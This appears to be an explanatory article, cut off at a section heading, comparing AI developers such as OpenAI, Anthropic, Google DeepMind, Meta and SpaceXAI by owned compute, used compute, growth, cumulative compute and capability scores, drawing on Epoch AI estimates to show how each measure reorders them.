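# How the choice of measure changes which AI developers look most responsible

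## What does it mean to measure an AI developer's responsibility?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models. Well-known developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google and Meta, which each have their own AI lab. To judge which of them bears the most responsibility for the effects of AI, we have to compare them by some measure, such as how much computing power they own or use, how fast that computing power grows, how far they advance what AI can do, or how much care they take. These measures rank the companies differently.

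Computing power shows how the choice of measure matters. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little and rented what they needed, but their computing power was growing faster than the world's total. The total roughly tripled during 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. Critics can therefore name different companies without miscalculating. One who ties responsibility to size will name Google, while one who ties it to growth rate will name OpenAI or Anthropic.

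People in the field measure computing power for AI, or "compute", in chips, operations per second or total operations performed. Chips differ a lot in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI instead converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

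### The companies behind a model

A model developer designs and trains a model. Some developers belong to a parent company, as Google DeepMind does to Google and Meta Superintelligence Labs does to Meta. A chip owner has bought hardware, and a cloud provider rents hardware out. One firm can fill several of these roles. Google owns chips, rents them to outsiders and develops models. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also develops models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor.

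Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than AI development. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers, which build the most capable models, do not own the chips they use. The two groups also have financial ties. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which describes the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anyone who attributes a harm to "the developer" therefore has to decide whether the term includes the companies that fund it, supply its computing power or resell its models.

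Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces the model by adjusting it as chips process a vast body of data. The compute this takes is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. One training run uses far more compute than one answer, but a model gives a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference, including web search and translation for billions of users, took the majority of all AI compute.

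The balance between research and serving customers can look quite different inside a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving its products. The year before, research and training took the larger share. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. These are shares of spending, not of computing power, and the remainder includes Anthropic's own staff using Claude, which is technically inference. The split still matters for responsibility, because chips that serve customers spread the use of an existing model, while chips used for research help create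 the next one. Two developers with equal numbers of chips may therefore be adding to rather different risks.

### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers at least four ideas, which a hypothetical case can distinguish. A criminal buys access to a model through a cloud service and uses it to break into a hospital's network. One company trained the model, and another owns the chips it ran on.

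Both companies causally contributed to the break-in, because it would not have happened in this way without both the model and the chips. A company can contribute in this sense without being at fault. Causal contribution also tends to rise with the amount of activity, which makes compute a tempting measure of it. Sastry and colleagues give some support for this measure, since they regard the amount of compute as one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, other things equal. They also report the objection that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

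Blame depends on what a company knew or should have foreseen, and how it responded. If a model is misused in a way its developer had already seen before releasing it, the developer deserves blame however many chips it has. A much larger developer that took every reasonable precaution may deserve none. Judging blame therefore requires evidence about conduct, meaning how carefully a company manages the risks it creates, which a count of chips doesn't provide.

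A duty can also arise simply because someone is able to act. The cloud company may have done nothing wrong, but it can cut off the criminal's access. Sastry and colleagues call this property of hardware excludability. A chip's owner can shut a user out, whereas access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict. On this view, large chip owners have heavy duties even if they train no frontier models themselves. One objection is that the power to cut off a customer is of little use to a provider that does not know what the customer is doing, and finding out would mean reading other people's work. The duty then depends on knowledge as well as control, and it can be hard to tell who has control. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not operate the machines.

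Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose. Some rules don't require fault, so a company can be liable even if nobody would blame it. Liability can also miss a company that almost everybody would blame. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists "ownership without liability" among the standing obstacles in this area, meaning that firms claim the rights over an AI system while avoiding responsibility for its effects. It also lists the problem of "many hands", in which so many parties help to build and run a system that each can shift responsibility to another. This problem arises even in the hospital case, which involves only two companies.

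### Accountability

To be accountable is to have to answer to someone, against a standard, with consequences for falling short. Xia and colleagues describe it in much the same terms, as a requirement that actors justify what they do to an overseeing authority which has the power to impose consequences. Stated in full, an accountability arrangement names who answers, to whom, for what, and by what standard. Xia and colleagues add a further element, redress, by which they mean some mechanism for repairing the harm or compensating those who suffered it. (They use "responsibility" more narrowly than the four senses above, for the assignment of who answers to whom.)

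In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to uses such as AI research and development, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. This establishes who is answerable and for what. The auditors would verify the figures, but auditors of this kind do not ordinarily punish anyone, so the power to hold a company to account would have to come from elsewhere. Lifland would like governments to support the scheme. Disclosure also sets no standard, so a company could truthfully report that 90% of its compute goes to making models more capable and break no rule until somebody sets a limit. Lifland offers the scheme as a first step that could later support such limits.

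League tables of developers have a wider version of the same gap, because they specify only what a developer is responsible for. Ranking first in computing power counts as a failing only under a rule about how much computing power is too much, or about what a company of that size owes to others.

### Stocks, flows, growth factors and shares

Much of the disagreement between rankings comes from four quantities that are easy to confuse. A street with two houses and some electric heaters illustrates the differences. Each heater draws one kilowatt and runs for 1,000 hours a year, and the owners install new ones on the first of January.

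| | Large house | Small house |
|---|---|---|
| Heaters in year 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Heaters in year 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Heaters added | 4 | 3 |
| Growth factor | 1.5 | 4 |
| Share of the street's heaters, year 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Electricity used in year 2 | 12,000 kWh | 4,000 kWh |
| Electricity used over both years | 20,000 kWh | 5,000 kWh |

The heaters in a house are a stock, an amount that exists at a moment. The heaters added in a year are a flow, an amount per period, and so is the electricity used in a year. The growth factor is this year's amount divided by last year's. It carries no information about size: the small house has by far the higher factor and yet added fewer heaters. A share is one party's part of a total, and it moves only when that party grows at a different pace from everyone together. The rule is

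new share = old share × (own growth factor ÷ growth factor of the total).

The small house began with one in nine of the street's heaters. Its stock grew by a factor of 4 and the street's by a factor of 16/9, so its share rose from 11% to 25%. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and at some point the two companies' growth would start to be limited by how fast the whole industry can make chips.

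People most often overlook the last row of the table. A fleet of chips is a stock, like the heaters, and the operations it performs in a year are a flow, like a year's electricity. Cumulative compute is the running total of those operations from some starting date, which makes it a stock again, like the reading on the meter. A developer can shrink its fleet by selling chips, but its cumulative compute never falls.

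Multiplying a company's chip count by the number of operations each chip can perform in a year can overstate how much computing the company did. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the H100's specified speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second as its yardstick. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that comes to about 6 × 10²² operations per chip (simple arithmetic, not an Epoch AI estimate). Real chips run below their peak speed and are idle some of the time. A fast-growing company also has fewer chips in January than in December. If its fleet quadruples at a steady rate over the year, the average size is only 54% of the final size, so a calculation that applies the December count to the whole year credits the company with nearly twice as many operations as it could have performed.

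### Four choices behind a ranking

Measured growth depends on which quantity is chosen. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, and that power tripled in 2025. Measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, the same expansion was fourfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending is another possible measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and a dollar buys more computing each year. Conduct is harder to quantify. Most of the accountability metrics that Xia and colleagues collected are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has assigned a given role, and two companies that both answer yes may differ greatly in practice.

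Deciding which computing to count as a developer's own can matter more than choosing which quantity to measure. Google says that about half of its computing capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also some business users of Google's own models. DeepMind's share therefore depends on how much of that use is attributed to it, and Epoch AI can only guess that the share is a little under half of the company's total. For OpenAI, the uncertainty is whether to include the Microsoft-run service, which would add perhaps 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's compute.

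The ranking also depends on the period measured. A ranking for a single December places developers that installed chips that autumn higher, and a running total depends somewhat on its start date. If a developer's yearly operations grow fourfold every year, the latest year accounts for three quarters of its total to date, compared with a third if they grow by a factor of 1.5. Starting the total earlier therefore adds little for a fast-growing developer but a lot for one that was large early on and has grown slowly since.

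The last choice is whether to measure size or change. The 2025 comparison of Google with OpenAI and Anthropic depends on this choice, but also on an unstated difference in boundaries: Google's figure covers what a parent company owns, while OpenAI's covers what a developer uses. When individual laboratories are compared, the order by size is unclear. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the margins of error are wide enough to reverse the order.

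## Who ranks first by total compute, and who by compute growth?

At the end of 2025, Google as a whole owned about three times as much compute as either OpenAI or Google DeepMind used. Epoch AI published tentative figures for the five developers with the most compute in May 2026, and in September it published fuller estimates with 90% intervals, the ranges it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. The table gives both sets of estimates in millions of H100 equivalents (H100e).

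| Developer | Used, May estimate | Used, September median (90% interval) | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | very little |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's total | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google: 5.0 (4.3–5.9) |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's total | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta: 2.3 (1.9–2.8) |
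| SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX: about 0.55 |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, as electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions followed Nvidia's sales mix. The mix matters because the newer GB200 draws 1.8 kilowatts, compared with about 1.3 for an H100 in a typical server, but does two and a half times the work. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The result was 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million calculated from the power figures.

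Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows a wider margin of error because OpenAI had some interest in making Anthropic look small. Evidence about particular data centres fits the estimate. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000 more and probably serves Anthropic as well. Anthropic also rents chips from Amazon and Google elsewhere.

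Google DeepMind's figure is a product of three numbers. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, perhaps 69% of them were up and running, and DeepMind's research and models took perhaps 46% of those. The last number is largely a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two thirds plausible. Meta's laboratory has the same problem. SpaceX, by contrast, has stated how many chips its two data centres near Memphis contain, so the smallest of the five developers has the firmest estimate. (Even so, Epoch AI's launch article has 615,000 for SpaceXAI and its documentation has 635,000.)

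If the errors in these estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the published intervals imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind. This is a simple calculation, not an Epoch AI result, but it shows that first place is very uncertain. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain. The same calculation gives Anthropic less than a 10% chance of having used more compute than OpenAI, and Epoch AI is even more confident that OpenAI was ahead, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025.

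The list leaves out Chinese developers and the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about a million H100e, so any single Chinese developer is unlikely to belong near the top. The count excludes smuggled chips and whatever Chinese firms rent abroad.

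Total compute is a poor guide to the size of a single training run. SpaceXAI comes last in the table, yet its Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers with more compute may have done larger runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training compute at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went on the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A measure that counts only the training compute of finished models, as legal thresholds tend to, therefore misses most of a developer's compute use.

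### Owned compute and used compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. On that basis, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta lead the ranking, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost disappear from it. The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, or about 14 million. Subtracting what Google and Meta owned leaves about 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, four times what OpenAI used. None of those three has a laboratory in the table above, but they own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

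Epoch AI's median estimate is that Google had 3.4 million chips running, twice OpenAI's 1.7 million. The 5 million figure for Google, nearly three times OpenAI's, counts all the chips that manufacturers had sold to it, including some still in storage or waiting for installation. Some of Google's running chips were also working for its cloud customers, including Anthropic, so adding the chips Google owns to the chips Anthropic uses counts the rented ones twice.

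Meta's position depends even more on whether we rank the parent or the laboratory. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI used, but Meta Superintelligence Labs ranks fourth of the five. The difference is mostly compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not generative AI. Outside analysts put the recommenders' share of its chips at 50–60% in mid-2025, though only in passing remarks on a podcast. Excluding recommenders makes sense if the concern is the most capable general-purpose models. But the two kinds of compute are hard to separate, because Meta's recommenders are also large transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and Epoch AI does not know how much of DeepMind's research serves Google's advertising.

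Ownership is not always clear-cut either. Epoch AI assigns it informally, and outside investors own part of some data centres that it credits to xAI. Anthropic, meanwhile, is becoming more than a simple tenant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the confidential version of the company's prospectus, Anthropic has about $161 billion of lease obligations for equipment connected with the chip company Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless there is a default. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes the plan behind such leases. Partners will supply the site, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity for itself so that it depends less on suppliers that compete with it. A company that holds chips on a five-year lease it cannot break has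 much of the control that normally comes with owning them, but a ranking by formal ownership would credit it with almost no compute.

### Colossus 1

When xAI rented out its Colossus 1 data center, the compute moved to Anthropic in a ranking by use but stayed with xAI in a ranking by ownership. xAI opened the site near Memphis in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips and used it for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, by then more than 220,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e), along with part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, which over a year is more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium.

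If the lease of Colossus 1 had already been in force in December 2025, Anthropic would have used about 1.47 million H100e instead of 1.19 million, putting it within 7% of DeepMind's median. SpaceXAI would have used 0.34 million instead of 0.62 million. Anthropic would then have used more than four times as much compute as SpaceXAI, rather than less than twice as much, even though the same chips would have been running in the same places. SpaceX's rank among owners would not have changed.

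SpaceXAI's compute didn't actually shrink, because SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2. By the middle of 2026 the two sites together held around 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, or somewhat less after subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, perhaps another 280,000 H100e. SpaceX's other tenant, Anthropic, is also a Google customer.

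The lease also shows how easily a ranking by use can misattribute past compute. One of Epoch AI's tables of record-breaking data centres lists Colossus 1 in September 2024 and again in February 2025, with SpaceXAI as owner and Anthropic as user. The user column apparently shows the current user, since Anthropic did not become a customer until May 2026. Anyone who totalled past compute from that column would credit Anthropic with more than a year and a half of a competitor's use.

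Who uses these chips can change again just as fast. CNA reported that the confidential prospectus contained agreements with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, largely cancellable at 90 days' notice. The public version lists up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. A quarter of a million chips could therefore return to SpaceXAI's count within a few months. The rented chips belong in Anthropic's count when judging what it is doing with AI, because Anthropic decides what runs on them, but SpaceX is the company that could refuse to supply them.

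### Models that run on another company's cloud

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly. Epoch AI counts the chips behind these cloud services differently for the two developers because their accounting differs. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude on other companies' clouds and books all the revenue, so its total of 1.19 million H100e includes them. They make up roughly 10% of that total. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue from Microsoft's service and did not pay for the chips, so its total of 1.74 million H100e probably excludes them.

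OpenAI and Anthropic stay in the same order when both are measured on the same basis. If all such compute counts, the extra 25% or so raises OpenAI's figure to about 2.2 million and Anthropic's doesn't change. If none of it counts, Anthropic's figure falls to about 1.07 million and OpenAI's doesn't change.

The comparison with DeepMind depends more on which chips are counted. Its 1.58 million includes the chips on which Google Cloud runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for businesses. Those chips work out to about 600,000 H100e on Epoch AI's median assumptions. Without them DeepMind would fall to about 1 million, level with Meta's laboratory and probably behind Anthropic. But OpenAI's total includes the chips that serve its own business customers, so it is fairer to count every chip that runs a developer's models, whoever operates it. That makes OpenAI's lead over DeepMind larger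 than the medians in the table suggest.

Revenue is an awkward basis for deciding whose compute it is. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives any share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. If compute is assigned to whoever receives the revenue, an amount perhaps a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet stopped counting as OpenAI's that month, although it still ran OpenAI's models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that compute has no generally accepted accounting standard like the ones that let investors compare companies' finances. The two developers' treatment of cloud sales illustrates the effect of lacking one.

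### The order by growth

Epoch AI also has estimates for the end of 2024, so we can calculate growth for all five developers. We calculated the last two columns below from the medians in Epoch AI's documentation and launch article, in millions of H100e. The rows for Google and Meta as owners cover everything the parent company had bought, and the world row uses Epoch AI's finding that the total roughly tripled.

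| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth factor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 5.7 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 4.5 | 1.36 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 3.8 | 1.16 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 0.41 |
| Google, as owner | 1.36 | 4.98 | 3.7 | 3.62 |
| Meta, as owner | 0.83 | 2.31 | 2.8 | 1.48 |
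| World | about 7 | about 20 | about 3 | about 13 |

Anthropic moves from third by size to first by growth, and DeepMind from second to fourth. Epoch AI wrote in May that Anthropic was "probably" growing faster than OpenAI, and the estimates don't support a much stronger claim. If their errors are independent, the intervals imply a roughly 70% chance that Anthropic grew faster. Anthropic's compute figures for 2024 and 2025 also come from different methods. Epoch AI derived the first from a $2.5 billion cloud bill and the second from OpenAI's memo about electrical power, so a bias in either method would directly distort the growth factor. The gap is smaller when measured by spending alone, with Anthropic's cloud bill growing 2.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's 2.4-fold.

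OpenAI's growth factor also depends on the method. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from spending for both years, it got 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, which is above the power-based figure, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. The resulting growth factor of 3.2 would put OpenAI behind both DeepMind and Meta's laboratory and barely ahead of the world as a whole. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and the spending method needs more assumptions. That seems right, but OpenAI's second place by growth still depends on its 2024 figure, on which the two methods disagree by nearly a third.

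The stock of compute that Google owns grew by a factor of 3.7, faster than the world's, mainly because its stock of TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, quadrupled. So Google, though already a large incumbent, gained share among owners in the same year that OpenAI and Anthropic gained share among users. The stock Meta owns grew a little more slowly than the world's.

No comparable estimate covers all five developers for 2026. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's prospectus gives only dollar figures, without power figures or a breakdown by chip type. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much. If the reported $6.8 billion for all of 2025 is right and covers the same costs, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half of that year, which means its spending has roughly doubled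 every six months.

Spending is an unreliable measure of computing power in this period. Rental prices per chip-hour rose by around 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would make spending grow faster than capacity. But some of Anthropic's new capacity is identifiable. Colossus 1 and an expansion of Project Rainier together added nearly half a million H100e, enough to bring Anthropic to about 1.7 million by the middle of 2026, roughly where OpenAI had been six months before. Anthropic's actual total must be higher, because it was also renting more from other providers.

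OpenAI was still the bigger spender. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. UA.News reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, which would be about $22 billion over a full year at that rate.

The choice of unit affects growth rankings as well as size rankings. Epoch AI warns that H100e is a better measure for training than for other work, which may be limited by a chip's memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity for "agentic inference", running models that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times. A developer that mostly runs agents on the newest chips would appear to grow considerably faster if measured by agentic inference capacity.

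### Growth factor and absolute increase

Suppose one company goes from 10,000 chips to 100,000 and another from 1 million to 2 million. The smaller company has grown tenfold and the larger has merely doubled, but the larger one has added 1 million chips and the smaller one 90,000. If extra chips bring extra risk, the company with the less impressive growth factor has added eleven times as much of it. The two quantities are connected by

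increase = starting size × (growth factor − 1),

and a growth factor leaves out the starting size. That is why it singles out small companies and late entrants. A new developer has to buy its first large cluster at some point, and when it does, it divides a normal purchase by almost nothing. For a company that had no chips at all last year the growth factor doesn't even exist.

xAI went through this. Of the 203,000 H100e that it used at the end of 2024, about 167,000 were in Colossus 1, which had not existed at the start of the year. If the rest is a fair ceiling on what it had before, its compute grew at least fivefold in 2024. In 2025 it added about twice as many H100e as it had possessed at the start of that year and came last of the five by growth factor. A critic who ranked developers by growth factor would have condemned xAI in the first year and passed over it in the second, when it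 was adding far more.

The same pattern appears at a larger scale with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's compute grew faster in 2025, rising from 54% of OpenAI's to 68%, but the gap between them widened from 177,000 H100e to 553,000. Because Anthropic started from a smaller base, its compute would have had to grow by a factor of 7.5 to match OpenAI's absolute increase. Of the five laboratories, OpenAI added the most compute, followed by DeepMind and then Anthropic, which is the same as their order by total compute. Among owners of compute, Google added more than OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined added as users.

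Growth factors also make no distinction between new chips and chips that change hands. In the thought experiment with Colossus 1, Anthropic's factor for 2025 would have been 7.0 instead of 5.7, although the world had no more compute than before. (The rent may well help SpaceX to pay for more chips later, and some responsibility for those might reasonably fall on Anthropic. But that takes an argument about incentives, and the factor doesn't supply one.)

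Growth rates help predict which developers will need the closest attention in two years. If both companies kept up their 2025 rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI after about 20 months, in the second half of 2027. The estimates are too rough for that date to be reliable, and Epoch AI noted that some forecasters expected the two to be level sooner, with 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. To judge who has contributed most so far, we need to compare amounts of compute instead.

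### Cumulative compute

Compute can be measured as a current or a cumulative amount. At recent rates of growth, the two differ little as measures, because operations from earlier years add little to the cumulative total. A developer that has been running data centres for ten years therefore gains little from its extra years over one that started in 2023.

Let U be the compute that a developer uses in the latest year, and suppose that its use has always multiplied by g from one year to the next. The year before, it used U/g, and the year before that U/g². Its all-time total is

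T = U + U/g + U/g² + …

Dividing every term by g gives the same series without its first term. So T − T/g = U, and the latest year's share of the total is

U/T = 1 − 1/g.

At g = 4, the latest year accounts for 75% of the total, and the latest two years for 94%. The latest year's share falls to 67% at g = 3, 50% at g = 2, and 9% at g = 1.1.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the formula. Its fleet was about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the fleet grew at a steady rate within each year, its average size was about 214,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. OpenAI therefore had about 900,000 H100e-years of compute available in 2025, where one H100e-year is the work a single H100e could do in a year. Assuming fourfold annual growth before 2024 adds about 74,000 H100e-years for that earlier period. The total through 2025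 is then 1.19 million H100e-years, and 2025 accounts for 76% of it, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

The same method gives a cumulative ranking of all five developers. The numbers below are in thousands of H100e-years and are based on simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's medians, with fourfold growth assumed for years without estimates. They measure the capacity available to each developer, because Epoch AI does not estimate how long chips sat idle.

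| Developer | During 2025 | All earlier years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 900 | 290 | 1,190 |
| Google DeepMind | 880 | 300 | 1,180 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 540 | 180 | 720 |
| Anthropic | 560 | 150 | 710 |
| SpaceXAI | 370 | 150 | 520 |

Ranking developers by total compute moves none of them more than one place from their rank by current compute. OpenAI and DeepMind are nearly tied, as are Meta's laboratory and Anthropic, by margins far smaller than the error in the estimates. The table probably understates the older laboratories' totals slightly, because Google and Meta were doing large-scale AI research well before the present boom. If their laboratories' compute grew threefold a year before 2025 instead of fourfold, DeepMind would lead OpenAI by about 6% and Meta's laboratory would lead Anthropic by about 7%. Past compute can therefore decide the order within these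 near ties, but it cannot make SpaceXAI a leader or put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

Fast growth is only part of the explanation, because differences in growth rates also matter. By the formula, a developer's all-time total is its latest year's use multiplied by g/(g − 1). If every developer had the same g, they would all have the same multiplier, and the rankings by all-time total and by latest year's use would agree however slowly they grew. When growth rates differ, slow growth magnifies the effect of the difference. If one developer grows 5.7-fold a year and another threefold, their multipliers are 1.2 and 1.5, so the slower one has the larger all-time total only if its current use is more than about 80% of the faster one's. With growth factors of 1.5 and 1.1, which is more like the situation with carbon emissions, the multipliers are 3 and 11, and the slower developer could have the larger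 all-time total with little more than a quarter of the other's current use.

Current use and all-time total would diverge sooner for a developer that gave up compute. If SpaceXAI had rented out Colossus 1 without expanding elsewhere, its current use would have fallen by nearly half while its all-time total kept rising.

It is unclear how long the industry can sustain such growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers hold most of the world's compute, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if worldwide spending on data centres, which was already approaching $1 trillion, more than doubled annually.

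If developers bought the same number of chips each year instead of increasing their purchases, growth factors would fall quickly. A fleet that had just grown from 1 million to 4 million chips, and kept adding 3 million a year, would grow by a factor of 1.75 in the next year, then 1.43, then 1.3. After those three years, what a developer did in the 2020s boom would begin to affect its place in a cumulative ranking, and anyone ranking developers would have to justify choosing current or cumulative compute.

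## Who ranks first when the measure is growth in capability?

OpenAI has done the most to raise the capability of the best available AI models since 2023, if we credit each rise in the record to the company whose model set it. Its models account for about four fifths of the rise in the record on Epoch AI's scores. The other developers compare very differently with OpenAI on compute than on capability. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used about nine tenths as much compute as OpenAI, but Google has earned a sixth as much credit for raising the record. Anthropic's compute grew the fastest of the five main developers during 2025, but it set no records that year.

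### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a model gets a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI reports that most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years, because models then score too close to 100% for further progress to show. GPT-4, from March 2023, and a model from 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), makes them comparable by linking benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. If the same models do well on an old test and badly on a new one, the new test must be harder. A model that took only the new test can then be placed on the same scale as one that took only the old test.

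The formula comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score that a model can expect on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as models improve. Two benchmarks called ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index can expect its ARC-AGI score to rise from 25% to 72%, but its WeirdML score only from 39% to 59%. Near the 50% mark, one point on the index adds about α/4 to the expected score, which is five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML.

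Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about a model's compute, release date or developer, so a ranking by ECI does not simply repeat the compute rankings.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. A model at 160 is therefore not 7% more capable than one at 150. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that does not make the two rises equally dangerous. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled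 person would need. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply the horizon by four and a twenty-point rise by sixteen.

A single scale makes sense only if the benchmarks mostly agree, and they do. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models identically. A specialised model can score low on the index and still be very good in its own field, which matters if the concern is a specific harm such as hacking. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills that includes tests missing from the general one. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that those who publish their models' weights do this more.

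According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index's method and some of its researchers worked on the paper, although Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. Google is also one of the companies in the ranking, but the credit calculation does not make it look good.

### Crediting each rise to a developer

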